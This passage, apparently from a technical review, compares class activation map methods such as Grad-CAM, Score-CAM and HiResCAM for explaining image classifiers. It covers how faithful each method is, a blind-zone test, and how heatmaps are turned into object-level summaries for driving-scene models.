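In the rain example, removing the sky feature lowers the score from 1.25 to 0.25, and removing the reflections lowers it to 1. The weights are therefore 0.8 and 0.2, and the heatmap has 3.2 in the sky and 0.4 on the road. That is a ratio of eight to one, while the ratio of the true contributions is four to one. The map exaggerates the sky because a strongly active feature counts twice, once in the weight and again in the feature map that the weight multiplies. Dividing the fall in the score by the feature map's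 total activation would avoid this and give weights of 0.25 and 0.125, the same as Grad-CAM's.

Omae and Takahashi (2025), in *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers*, call Ablation-CAM simple and fast, while Eshghi and colleagues list the repeated ablations as its drawback. Ablation-CAM is probably fast compared with methods that try many combinations of feature maps, but it needs one extra pass through the network per feature map, and the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 of them.

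Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, avoid gradients because they can be noisy or vanish. They also give an example of what they call false confidence. Of three feature maps, the one with the highest Grad-CAM weight raised the class score least when they showed the network only the region it covered. Score-CAM turns this check into a weighting rule. It enlarges a feature map to the size of the photograph, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the photograph by the result, which darkens everything outside the feature's region. If $X$ is the photograph, $H^k$ the mask made from feature map $k$ and $s(\cdot)$ the class score, the weights are

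$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{s(X \odot H^k)}}{\sum_l e^{s(X \odot H^l)}},$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The published formula first subtracts the score of a baseline image, but this is the same for every feature map and cancels out.

All these weights are positive, even for a feature that counts against the class, so Score-CAM cannot show negative evidence. The masks also darken the photographs, so when a network classifies scenes as day or night, its scores might reflect the masks as much as the features.

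The method is also slow, since it too needs one pass per feature map. The small weather network of Ouattara and colleagues runs at 25 frames a second on a Raspberry Pi. At that speed, 512 passes would take about 20 seconds for one heatmap. Pham (2023), in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, adds that the computation these methods need depends on the resolution of the image and the size of the network.

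Score-CAM does well when researchers hide the half of each photograph that the heatmap marks as less important. On 2,000 ImageNet images, the network's confidence fell by an average of 31.5 per cent with Score-CAM and 47.8 per cent with Grad-CAM. However, some of this advantage comes from the test itself, which masks the photograph in much the same way as Score-CAM does when it chooses its weights. Another common argument for Score-CAM is that it covers more of the objects when there are several. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM often struggles with such images and that Score-CAM improves on it but still misses relevant regions. Wider coverage makes a better explanation only if the network used all of those objects, and a classifier might recognise a wet street from just one of five umbrellas.

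Opti-CAM searches for the weights that make the best mask. It starts with one adjustable number $\beta_k$ per feature map, turns these into positive weights with a softmax, and adds up the weighted feature maps. The enlarged and rescaled sum serves as a mask $H_\beta$, and the method adjusts the numbers to maximise the class score of the masked photograph:

$$\alpha = \operatorname{softmax}(\beta^*), \qquad \beta^* = \arg\max_\beta\ s(X \odot H_\beta).$$

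Every step of the search takes a forward and a backward pass. The search finds the mask that maximizes the network's score for the class, which may not match what raised the score in the original photograph. *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* (Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from weights to formulas. Its system, SyCAM, automatically generates a weighting rule that does well on whatever evaluation metric the user picks. A high score on that metric is weak evidence of faithfulness unless the metric measures faithfulness.

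Eigen-CAM ignores the class altogether. It treats the values of all the feature maps at one position as a list of numbers, and finds the combination of feature maps that captures the most variation across positions (the first principal component). If $v_k$ is the share of feature map $k$ in that combination, then

$$\alpha_k = v_k.$$

This takes one forward pass and a small matrix calculation. Omae and Takahashi note that the map does not reflect contributions to the class prediction. It shows what is prominent in the feature maps and leaves out everything the network does with them afterwards. In the rain example, it would show only the sky for rain, fog or any other class, because the sky feature is the more active of the two.

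### A weight at each position

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified a problem with Grad-CAM's averaging step. A small example is enough to show it. Suppose a network has one feature map, which responds to a smooth grey texture. The texture appears in the sky at the top left and on the road at the bottom left. The last layer has a separate weight for each position and uses only the top-left cell:

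$$A = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The class score is 1 × 3 = 3, and all of it comes from the sky. The gradients are the entries of $W$, so their average is 0.25, and Grad-CAM gives

$$L^{\text{Grad-CAM}} = 0.25\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.75&0\\0.75&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The road is as bright as the sky, although the grey on the road could take any value without changing the score.

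A different weight would not solve this, because it would still multiply both cells equally. XGrad-CAM gives the feature map a weight of 0.5 and each cell a value of 1.5. The total is 3, which equals both the class score and the fall in the score when the feature map is removed. The heatmap therefore satisfies conservation and sensitivity exactly, yet half of it lies on a region that the network does not use. Those requirements apply to whole feature maps and do not limit how a heatmap spreads a feature's contribution over the image.

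HiResCAM leaves out the averaging and multiplies each value by its own gradient:

$$L^{\text{HiResCAM}}_{ij} = \sum_k g^k_{ij}\, A^k_{ij}.$$

For display, software then replaces negative values with zero, as in Grad-CAM. In the example, HiResCAM gives 3 to the sky and 0 to the road. It takes the same amount of computation as Grad-CAM, which also computes the gradients before averaging them.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM marks exactly the positions that raise the class score when a network has a single fully connected layer after the last feature maps. As with CAM, this is because the score is a constant plus the sum of every feature value times its weight. The gradients are those weights, so the map's values before ReLU add up to the score minus the constant. The result is not guaranteed with several fully connected layers, because a gradient describes only the effect of a small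 change.

Averaging can also hide evidence. If the last layer in the example gave the road a weight of −1 instead of 0, the two gradients would average to zero and the Grad-CAM heatmap would be blank. HiResCAM would give the sky 3 and the road −3 before ReLU, so the sky would remain visible.

LayerCAM also has a weight at each position, but uses only positive gradients:

$$L^{\text{LayerCAM}}_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \max(0,\, g^k_{ij})\, A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

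LayerCAM is meant to produce usable maps from early layers, whose finer grids show more detail, and to combine them with maps from deeper layers. Each map takes about as much computation as a Grad-CAM map. In the example, LayerCAM agrees with HiResCAM. The two differ where features with opposite effects overlap, because LayerCAM does not subtract the evidence against the class. For the same reason, its values generally do not add up to the score.

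To test how much this matters on real photographs, Draelos and Carin took versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling and trained them on the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC 2012. They then compared each heatmap with the positions the network had used. For the ResNet, the average distance between the Grad-CAM heatmap and those positions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, with 1.05 for cars. The distance for HiResCAM was zero throughout, but this follows from the proof and is not an independent finding, since HiResCAM was also used to define those positions.

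Draelos and Carin then showed paid online workers the two heatmaps for 250 pairs of image and class, without saying which was which. Five people judged each pair. For most classes, they more often picked Grad-CAM's map as bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For cars, 52 per cent of answers favoured Grad-CAM on focus and 38 per cent favoured HiResCAM. Grad-CAM also matched the outlines of the objects slightly better. For the ResNet, its average overlap was 31.8 per cent, against 29.1 per cent for HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's heatmaps were therefore more plausible, even though they were less faithful to the network. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging spreads the map beyond the positions the network used, and that in a photograph of an object this often covers more of the object.

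### A network with a blind zone

Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied the same flaw by building networks that cannot use part of the image. They began with a theorem about a network with one convolutional layer, a max-pooling layer that keeps the largest value in each small block, and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid to zero, so almost nothing in the lower half of the image can affect the class score. All other weights are random. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the underlying image patch is not completely black, even in the lower half.

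The theorem applies to networks before training, whose random weights are symmetric around zero. Before ReLU, the value at any position is therefore as likely to be negative as positive. ReLU keeps only the positive values, which makes the average positive. The theorem thus proves that Grad-CAM does nothing to suppress an unused region, but it does not show that the region will be bright in any particular network.

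Their experiment used a trained network similar to VGG-16, without its last pooling layer, so its final feature maps had a 14×14 grid. In the first of the three fully connected layers that follow, they permanently set all weights for the lowest 9 rows of the grid to zero. The receptive fields of the remaining 5 rows reach far enough down the image that only the lowest 54 of its 224 rows of pixels, or 24 per cent, could not affect the score. The network with this blind zone predicted the correct ImageNet class 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same network without it. The loss is modest, probably because most ImageNet photographs have their subject near the centre.

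They then made two sets of 100 images. Each image has one animal in the blind zone and another of the same kind above it. For STACK-MIX, they joined the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the lowest 54 rows of another. For STACK-GEN, they had the image generator DALL·E 3 draw one animal stacked on top of another, which avoids the visible seam in the STACK-MIX images. Since nothing in the blind zone can affect the score, a heatmap that shows what the network used should be dark there.

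Their measure compares the size of the heatmap inside the blind zone with the size of the whole heatmap:

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert L_{\text{blind}} \rVert_2}{\lVert L \rVert_2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The table shows $\mu$ multiplied by 100, with the mean and spread over each set of images.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
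| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |

Each score is 100 times the square root of the share of the heatmap's squared values that lies in the blind zone, so it is not a percentage of the heatmap. A uniform map has 24 per cent of its total in the blind zone but scores $100\sqrt{54/224}$, or about 49. A map that scores 22.7, the average for Grad-CAM, has only about 5 per cent of its squared values there. Grad-CAM therefore puts much less in the blind zone than a uniform map would, but it should put nothing there.

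All seven methods with a single weight per feature map failed to some extent. Eigen-CAM did slightly worse than a uniform map, which is unsurprising because it ignores the layers that contain the blind zone. Grad-CAM++ and Opti-CAM, both designed as improvements on Grad-CAM, scored worse than it did. HiResCAM scored exactly zero, although its guarantee does not extend to a network with three fully connected layers. It multiplies each feature value by its gradient, which is zero if the value cannot affect the network's score. LayerCAM was not in the comparison, but its formula would produce zero for the same reason.

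The images were a hard test because each had an animal of the predicted kind in the blind zone, where the filters would respond to it strongly. An ordinary photograph might produce fainter errors. However, the fully connected layers ignored 9 of the 14 rows of the grid, and the measure counts only the lowest 54 rows of pixels, so it leaves out any brightness that Grad-CAM gave to the ignored cells further up.

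### Which driving classifiers are affected

Most current convolutional classifiers avoid this flaw if the heatmap is computed at the last convolutional layer. When global average pooling comes before a linear last layer, the gradient is the same at every position in a feature map, so Grad-CAM matches CAM up to a constant factor. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM does too, and they list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as networks of this type.

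The ResNet18 that Alhasoun and González used to classify streets in Boston is therefore unaffected. Of the four networks that Maghsoumi and colleagues compared for street weather, only VGG has several fully connected layers in its standard form. A driving classifier with several such layers might well learn different weights for different positions, because a fixed camera always shows the sky at the top and the road at the bottom. If the car's own bonnet fills the lowest part of every image, the network could learn to give that strip almost no weight, and Grad-CAM could still highlight reflections of the sky in the paintwork. This prediction follows from the formula, and the experiments did not test it.

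Using an earlier layer gives a finer grid but loses the protection that global average pooling provides. Even in a ResNet, the layers after an early feature map can treat its positions differently, so the gradients vary across positions and averaging them can again mark regions that had no effect on the score. HiResCAM's proof does not apply to earlier layers either, but the method still gives zero to any value that cannot affect the score.

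Global average pooling does not help every method. XGrad-CAM still agrees with Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, because a weighted average of equal gradients is the same as a plain one. But Score-CAM gives every feature map a positive weight, even one that the classification layer multiplies by zero, and Eigen-CAM does not use the classification layer's weights. Both can therefore highlight a feature that the classifier does not use for the class.

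HiResCAM's heatmap was also misleading in the experiment with the blind zone. Once enlarged, it was blank over the lowest 61 per cent of the image, although only 24 per cent was unusable. Pixels in the remaining 37 per cent could still affect the score through the receptive fields of cells higher up. HiResCAM correctly identified the feature-map cells that the fully connected layers ignored. The error came from enlarging the grid, which assumes that each cell describes only the patch of image directly beneath it.

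*FAME* (2026) examines this assumption by tracing positions in a feature map back to the pixels that influence them. In a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, the positions were influenced by regions of different sizes, some of them large. In a comparison of face-recognition networks, positions in a shallow network corresponded to fairly fixed local areas, but positions in deeper networks did not. *FAME* concludes that enlarged heatmaps can mislead and that CAM-based methods are unreliable. That conclusion seems too sweeping for the maps themselves, since CAM still divides the class score correctly among the cells. But the findings are a good reason not to read a dark area of the enlarged map as proof that the network did not use those pixels, even in a network with global average pooling.

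There is little reason to prefer Grad-CAM to HiResCAM for explaining the last convolutional layer. They take the same amount of computation and agree in networks with global average pooling. Where they disagree in a network with one fully connected layer, HiResCAM is correct. With more fully connected layers, neither is guaranteed to be right, but Grad-CAM adds a further error by averaging the gradients.

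### What replaces the feature map in a vision transformer

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps to weight. It cuts the photograph into patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. With patches of that size, a 224×224 image gives 196 patch tokens, which form a 14×14 grid. Taking the same entry from every token produces a grid that can serve as a feature map, so a model with 768 numbers per token has 768 such grids.

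Whether CAM works on these grids depends on how the model calculates its class score. If it averages the patch tokens and applies one linear layer, the score divides among the patches exactly as it does in a convolutional network with global average pooling. Many models instead add a class token, which collects information from the patches through attention, and calculate the score from that token alone. After the last attention layer, the patch tokens no longer affect the score, so their gradients are zero and a Grad-CAM map is blank. Grad-CAM then has to use an earlier layer, where the patches can still influence the class token. The path from that layer to the score is nonlinear, so the patches' values in the map have no guaranteed relation to their contributions to the score.

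In every attention layer, the class token gives each of the 196 patches a share of its attention, and these shares can be displayed as a heatmap. Eshghi and colleagues warn that attention shows how tokens exchange information, not which tokens matter for the final decision. A patch can receive a large share and contribute little. The shares are also the same whichever class the user asks about, so they cannot explain why the network classified a scene as rain instead of fog.

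A 2026 review covers several methods that use attention to explain a model's classification. Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method starts from the class score and passes relevance back through the attention layers and skip connections, and tries to keep the total relevance constant. It did better than displays of attention alone, but it requires access to the model's internals and separate rules for different model components. TS-CAM combines attention with a map of what each patch token indicates about the class. Prompt-CAM adds a learned token for each class to a pretrained model and maps that token's attention, so rain and fog each get their own map.

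Eshghi and colleagues also cover CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Its score for a phrase such as "a rainy street" can serve as a class score, which makes CLIP easier to explain than a vision-language model that answers in sentences. One method, gScoreCAM, uses gradients to select the most important channels (the equivalent of feature maps) and calculates Score-CAM weights only for those, which makes it about eight times as fast as Score-CAM on CLIP. But the heatmap depends on the wording, so "a rainy street" and "a wet road" could produce different maps of the same photograph.

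Enlarging the grid is also riskier than in a convolutional network, because attention can move information across the whole image in a single layer. By the later layers, the token for a patch of road may contain information about the sky, and the heatmap would still show that token's contribution on the road.

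## Turning a heatmap into a list of objects

Alhasoun and González had to identify the objects in their Boston heatmaps by eye, such as the stores, sidewalks and traffic lights that stood out for commercial throughways. This is practical for a handful of images, but finding out whether a classifier relies on traffic lights in general requires naming the objects under the bright areas of thousands of images. A second network can do this automatically.

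### The pipeline

The usual procedure has six steps.

1. The classifier labels an image, for example as dangerous.
2. CAM, Grad-CAM or a related method produces a heatmap for that label, and software enlarges it to the size of the image.
3. A separate segmentation network gives every pixel of the same image a category, such as road, car or person.
4. The software adds up the heatmap's values over the pixels of each category.
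5. It repeats this for many images and averages the results for each class.
6. The researcher compares the classes, for example to see whether people account for more of the heatmap in dangerous scenes than in safe ones.

The segmentation network supplies only the names, and only those it learned in training. Most driving categories identify an object but not its condition. If a rain classifier relies on reflections in a wet street, the list will show "road", just as it would if the classifier relied on lane markings. Semantic segmentation also merges objects of the same category, so a car braking directly ahead and a row of parked cars share one entry. Panoptic segmentation, which separates countable objects, would give each car its own entry. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) describes this method as a mainstream approach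 to urban driving scenes.

### Three quantities that can disagree

Write $L_p$ for the heatmap's value at pixel $p$, with no negative values, and $P_o$ for the set of pixels that belong to object category $o$. The heatmap share is the fraction of the heatmap's total that falls on the category:

$$h_o = \frac{\sum_{p \in P_o} L_p}{\sum_{p} L_p}.$$

*Lost in Context* (2024) uses this formula to divide a heatmap between an object and its surroundings. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) lists a version called the "Energy Game" that counts what falls inside a bounding box.

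Large objects collect a large share even from a heatmap that is equally bright everywhere. Dividing by the object's area corrects for this. If $a_o$ is the fraction of the image's pixels that belong to the category, the share per area is

$$d_o = \frac{h_o}{a_o} = \frac{\text{mean of } L \text{ over the object}}{\text{mean of } L \text{ over the image}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the object's average brightness equals the image's. *Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019) uses a similar measure, the outside–inside ratio, which is the mean value outside a bounding box divided by the mean value inside it.

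Neither quantity compares classes. The over-representation ratio does, by dividing an object's average in one class of images by its average over all images:

$$r_o^c = \frac{\text{average of } h_o \text{ over images of class } c}{\text{average of } h_o \text{ over all images}}.$$

This example uses an invented frame that a classifier has labelled dangerous. To calculate the third quantity, we assume that the frame's heatmap shares are also the averages for all dangerous frames, and that the fifth column gives the averages over the whole dataset.

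| Object | Area | Heatmap share | Share per area | Average share, all images | Over-representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 50% | 45% | 0.90 | 46% | 0.98 |
| Sky | 30% | 10% | 0.33 | 20% | 0.50 |
| Building | 15% | 25% | 1.67 | 18% | 1.39 |
| Car | 4% | 15% | 3.75 | 12% | 1.25 |
| Person | 1% | 5% | 5.00 | 4% | 1.25 |

Road ranks first by heatmap share, person by share per area, and building by over-representation ratio. A researcher could calculate any of these measures correctly and publish its top-ranked object as the one that the network associates with danger. However, the share shows where most of the heatmap lies, the share per area shows which objects are brightest for their size, and the ratio shows which objects gain most in this class.

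The ratio also depends on which quantity is measured. Bustos, Rhoads and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable, automated urban interventions to improve pedestrian and vehicle safety*, compute it from heatmap values, while *Predicting Driver Self-Reported Stress by Analyzing the Road Scene* (2021) computes it from the objects' areas. The area ratio needs no heatmap and describes only the images, not what the network used, but it is a good control. If people cover 1 per cent of dangerous frames and 0.8 per cent of all frames, their area ratio is 1.25, the same as their heatmap ratio in the table. Relative to their area, people would then get no more weight in dangerous scenes than in the full set, and their higher heatmap share would only reflect the larger area they cover.

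### Scene categories and cities

Zhou and colleagues included an early list of this kind in the paper that introduced CAM. They took 10 scene categories from SUN, a large collection of scene photographs, and used 4,675 images in which people had marked every object, with at least 200 images per category. Using features from a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet's object classes, they trained a linear classifier to separate each scene category from the rest and computed CAMs from its weights. Then they ranked objects by how often each overlapped with the bright regions.

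For two of the categories, dining room and bathroom, Zhou and colleagues compared the top six objects with the six most common in the photographs. This comparison is needed because a wall that appears in nearly every dining room will overlap with many bright regions by chance. They conclude that the bright regions often correspond to objects indicative of the scene. Using human annotations avoided errors from a segmentation network, but an overlap counts the same whether the object covers most of the heatmap or a small part of it. The features also came from a network trained to recognise objects, which makes it less surprising that objects stood out. There were no separate test images, so the heatmaps explain the classifiers on the same photographs they were trained on.

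*Deep Visual City Recognition Visualization* (Shi, Khademi and van Gemert, 2019) replaced the human annotations with a segmentation network. Its classifiers had to distinguish photographs of Tokyo from those of Pittsburgh, labels that, like "rain", don't name an object in the picture. The dataset had 76,000 images of each city, with 60 per cent used for training and 20 per cent each for validation and testing. VGG11 reached an accuracy of 99.98 per cent, ResNet18 99.96, and two shallow networks designed for the study 99.31 and 98.18.

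They analysed the Grad-CAM heatmaps in two ways. The first was clustering with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a flat plot. The heatmaps for the two cities mostly formed separate groups. When they plotted about 500 of VGG11's heatmaps with the selected parts of the photographs visible, similar objects tended to appear together. However, t-SNE received only the heatmaps, not the photographs, so it grouped them by the position and shape of their bright areas. Street cameras tend to record the same kind of object in the same part of the frame, and that alone could bring similar objects together.

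For the second analysis they kept only the pixels above a threshold and named them with a segmentation network that knows 150 categories. For each object they computed the fraction of its pixels that survived:

$$R_o = \frac{\text{selected pixels of object } o}{\text{all pixels of object } o},$$

with both counts added up over all images of one city. They left out objects that averaged fewer than 100 pixels. Skyscrapers and ground stood out only for Pittsburgh, and signboards and fences only for Tokyo.

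If the heatmap is 1 at selected pixels and 0 elsewhere, $R_o$ equals the share per area multiplied by the fraction of all pixels selected. It therefore rises for every object when the selected region grows, and reaches 1 for every object if the whole image is selected. For Tokyo, VGG11 and ResNet18 had higher ratios than the shallow networks for all the listed objects. Shi, Khademi and van Gemert take this as a sign that deep networks learn more meaningful features, but it may only mean that more of the deep networks' heatmap pixels passed the threshold.

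Their comparison of retrained networks is more informative. They rescaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and measured the average difference per pixel between two networks' heatmaps. The difference was 0.31 to 0.45 between architectures and 0.23 to 0.27 between two training runs of the same architecture, so retraining changed the heatmaps about 60 per cent as much, on average, as switching architecture. Yet the values of $R_o$ stayed similar after retraining. Lists averaged over many images therefore seem more stable than single heatmaps, which favours the pipeline, though a list that mostly reflected the layout of the images would be stable too.

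### Objects smaller than a heatmap cell

Each 32-pixel cell in a standard ResNet's heatmap covers 2 per cent of the picture, twice the area of the person in the invented frame.

Suppose the person is 16 pixels wide and 32 tall and stands at the centre of a cell, and that only this cell is bright, entirely because of the person. Bilinear interpolation spreads the cell's value over a square of 64×64 pixels, brightest in the middle. The person's pixels receive about 33 per cent of that value. A more distant pedestrian, 5 pixels wide and 15 tall, would receive about 6 per cent. The other 94 per cent would go to the road or the building behind, so one of them would rank first in the list, even though the network used neither.

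Share per area has the opposite weakness. The distant pedestrian would score about 42, but so would a drain cover of the same size in the same place. For an object much smaller than a heatmap cell, a high share per area shows only that the heatmap was bright nearby.

The same spreading blurs the edges of large objects. Where a building meets the sky, some of the value of a bright cell on the building spreads into the sky. *Region-CAM* (2025) tries to sharpen such maps by combining deep and shallow layers, then spreading the result over superpixels (small patches of similar pixels) to fit the object's outline. It is designed for training segmentation networks without pixel labels, where the map should fill the object. Such a map is riskier as an explanation because the network may have used only part of the object.

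Another option is to count the uncertain pixels separately. For plant images, *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) divides the heatmap into the plant's core, a band along its boundary, drawn with a radius of 6 pixels, and the background. For a driving heatmap with 32-pixel cells, the band would need to be much wider. A distant pedestrian would then lie entirely inside it, and the list would correctly show that the heatmap cannot separate the pedestrian from the surroundings.

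### Errors in the segmentation

Researchers often use a segmentation network as if its labels were correct. *The Harsh Truth* (2026), a study of harsh driving in Milan, reports that its model, OneFormer, scores 64.0 per cent on version 2.0 of Mapillary Vistas, a collection of labelled street images. *Street design and driving behavior* (2025) reports 67.4 per cent for OneFormer on a version with 66 categories. The score is mean intersection over union, which compares predicted and correct regions the same way it compares bounding boxes, then averages the result over categories. A score of 64 per cent for one object could mean that the predicted region covers the whole object plus an extra area 56 per cent of its size. A few misplaced pixels matter much more for a person who covers 1 per cent of the frame than for a road.

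*The Harsh Truth* combines Mapillary's categories into eleven broad ones, so it no longer matters if the segmentation network confuses two kinds of vehicle. A more serious danger for scene classification is that segmentation errors may depend on the scene class. If fog makes the network miss distant cars, cars will have a lower heatmap share in foggy images even if the classifier treats them the same in all weather. Researchers using BDD100K can check for this on the 10,000 images with human pixel labels by computing the list once with those labels and once with the predicted ones.

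### Thresholds, signs and averages

Many studies keep only the brightest part of a heatmap before counting. Zhou and colleagues kept everything above 20 per cent of the maximum to draw boxes around objects. Bustos and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 to select the regions that contribute most to the hazard score.

In the invented frame, changing only the threshold can change which object ranks first. Assume each object is evenly bright, with the person at 1, the car at 0.75, the building at 0.33, the road at 0.18 and the sky at 0.07. Without a threshold, the road has the largest share. A threshold of 0.2 removes the road and the sky, and the building then leads with 56 per cent of what remains. A threshold of 0.7 leaves only the car and the person, and the car leads with 75 per cent. A list that stays the same under several thresholds deserves more trust than one computed at a single threshold.

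Negative values raise a similar problem. In the earlier fog example, the map had 4 in the sky, −1 at the reflections and 0 in the other two cells. If we set the negative value to zero, the sky's heatmap share is 100 per cent. If we use absolute values, the share is 80 per cent. *Attribution Through the Decoder* uses absolute values to credit a region whichever way it pushed the output. Min-max rescaling gives the sky 1, the reflections 0 and each of the other two cells 0.2, even though those two cells had no effect, and the sky's share falls to 71 per cent.

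None of these percentages is a share of the class score. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that such shares require conservation, meaning that the map's values add up to the score. CAM satisfies this, apart from a constant and a fixed factor, as long as the negative values are kept. The sky then accounts for 133 per cent of the fog score and the reflections for −33 per cent, because the sky raised the score by more than the final total and the reflections lowered it.

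A few extreme pixels can also dominate a sum. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) found that this put plain gradient maps first when it scored methods on ResNet-50 by the share of attribution inside a bounding box. It ranked pixels instead, so for a box of $n$ pixels, the score is the fraction of the map's $n$ brightest pixels that lie inside. The same rule works for a segmented object, and a random map would score, on average, the object's share of the image.

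*Lost in Context* and *Attribution Through the Decoder* both compute an object's share of the heatmap within each image before averaging over images, so every image counts equally however strong its heatmap is. Share per area is harder to average because it is undefined when the object is missing, and a single image with a tiny, strongly highlighted pedestrian can outweigh hundreds of others. Dividing the average share by the average area avoids both problems.

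### The road is always in the middle

Driving images have nearly the same layout, with the road in the lower centre, the sky at the top and buildings along the sides. A heatmap that was bright in the lower centre whatever the picture showed would produce a list with "road" at the top. Dividing by area does not solve this, because the road would still be brighter than average.

Swapping heatmaps between images exposes the problem. One can lay the heatmaps of many other images over the segmentation of one image, compute each object's share for each heatmap, and average the results. The average shows what share each object would get from its usual position alone. Suppose that for the invented frame it is 46 per cent for road, 11 for sky, 26 for building, 15 for car and 2 for person. The true heatmap gave the first four nearly the same shares, but it gave the person 5 per cent instead of 2. Only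 the person's share therefore depends noticeably on using the image's own heatmap.

Swapping in heatmaps from the same class keeps whatever is typical of that class, while swapping in heatmaps from other classes also tests whether the class makes a difference. A match between true and swapped shares does not prove that the network ignores the road, because a classifier that examined the road surface in every image would produce the same match. If the shares match, the road's 45 per cent is compatible with both explanations.

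A baseline that takes less computation is to lay the dataset's average heatmap over each image. Mirroring each heatmap from left to right is a weaker test because the sky stays at the top and the road at the bottom, but it can show whether the heatmap matches the position of a cyclist on one side of the street.

One can also measure the layout of objects directly and check whether the heatmap adds information. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* for three networks that plan a car's path from six cameras. They found the image regions that mattered to the planned path by keeping or removing patches of the input, and summarised each map by how concentrated it was overall, within each camera's view and across cameras. They then used these measures to try to predict which planned paths would hit an obstacle, controlling for the number of visible objects,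 their spread and how unevenly they were distributed across the cameras.

The score is the probability that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen collision above a randomly chosen safe path, so guessing scores 0.5. The three controls together scored between 0.55 and 0.64, the map statistics about 0.77 for every planner, and both together between 0.77 and 0.80. The maps therefore contained information that the controls' simple description of the layout lacked. The controls were still useful because for one planner, GenAD, the number of objects alone scored 0.624, better than two of the three map statistics. However, the controls leave out the shape of the road and the speed of the car.

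### Object-level attribution for driving models

Recent work applies the same idea to networks that choose a driving action. These networks are similar to scene classifiers because they also give a whole image one label, such as "brake" or "forward".

In *Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) name the objects in an explanation without segmenting each new image. They trained a generator that represents a street scene as a set of adjustable ellipses, or blobs, of 40 types. To name the blobs, they checked which segmentation labels covered the pixels that changed when a blob changed, and added words such as "left" and "front" by hand. A gradient-based method then traces the driving decision back through the generated image to the blobs, producing a bar chart with entries such as "road", "left curb" and "front car". But the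 driving network receives an image rebuilt from the blobs, so details that the generator loses cannot appear in the chart.

In one scene, the charts showed that the network had chosen to go forward because of a green reflection on a building, which suggested that it recognised traffic lights mainly by colour and shape. To test this, the team added red circles to the view ahead. With the circles, 27.6 per cent of the network's decisions across the validation images were wrong, often because it braked. It might have made some of these mistakes without the circles, but the experiment supports the diagnosis far better than the charts alone.

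Area also affected their comparison of explanation methods. Their measure adds up the attribution on the few categories that most methods agree are important. With one category, often a traffic light that fills very few pixels, many methods scored badly because they could not locate it precisely. With three or more, such as car, road and sky, the regions covered almost the whole image and nearly every method scored well, so they chose two. Agreement among methods is also a weak standard, because methods that use similar gradients can make the same errors.

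In the later paper *Traffic Scene-Informed Attribution of Autonomous Driving Decisions*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) aim to make the underlying heatmap more accurate. Their method starts from feature values that no longer support the decision and moves in 100 small steps to the actual ones, adding up each feature's effect along the way. The product of gradients and feature maps, which HiResCAM also uses, determines the direction of each step. The resulting values add up approximately to the network's output, so they nearly meet the condition for reading a share of the heatmap as a share of the score.

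They tested it on a DenseNet that chooses between going forward, braking and turning left or right. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a finer map of gradients, did worst on all five measures. When the least relevant features were removed first, the new method scored 0.835 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.701, where higher is better. When the most relevant were removed first, the new method scored 0.136 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.251, where lower is better, and another method, SAMP, did slightly better than both with 0.125. In example images, they also greyed out the regions that other methods seemed to highlight wrongly, and the network's score did not fall significantly and sometimes rose. The method takes 28.64 seconds for one image, or about 0.9 seconds per image in batches of 32, so it suits analysis after a drive better than use on board.

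The same paper shows how to check a list of inputs. A second network predicts lane changes from summary statistics of the surrounding vehicles' motion, so its inputs already have names. Across all predictions, standard deviations received 1.6 per cent of the attribution and 75th percentiles 24.3 per cent. Shi, Li and colleagues retrained the network without each group in turn. Removing the standard deviations did not hurt accuracy, but removing the 75th percentiles reduced it significantly. Retraining tests whether a network needs an input, which differs slightly from whether the original network used it, but here the retraining results agreed with the attributions. The equivalent for driving images would be to retrain a classifier with all the people or all the traffic lights painted over.

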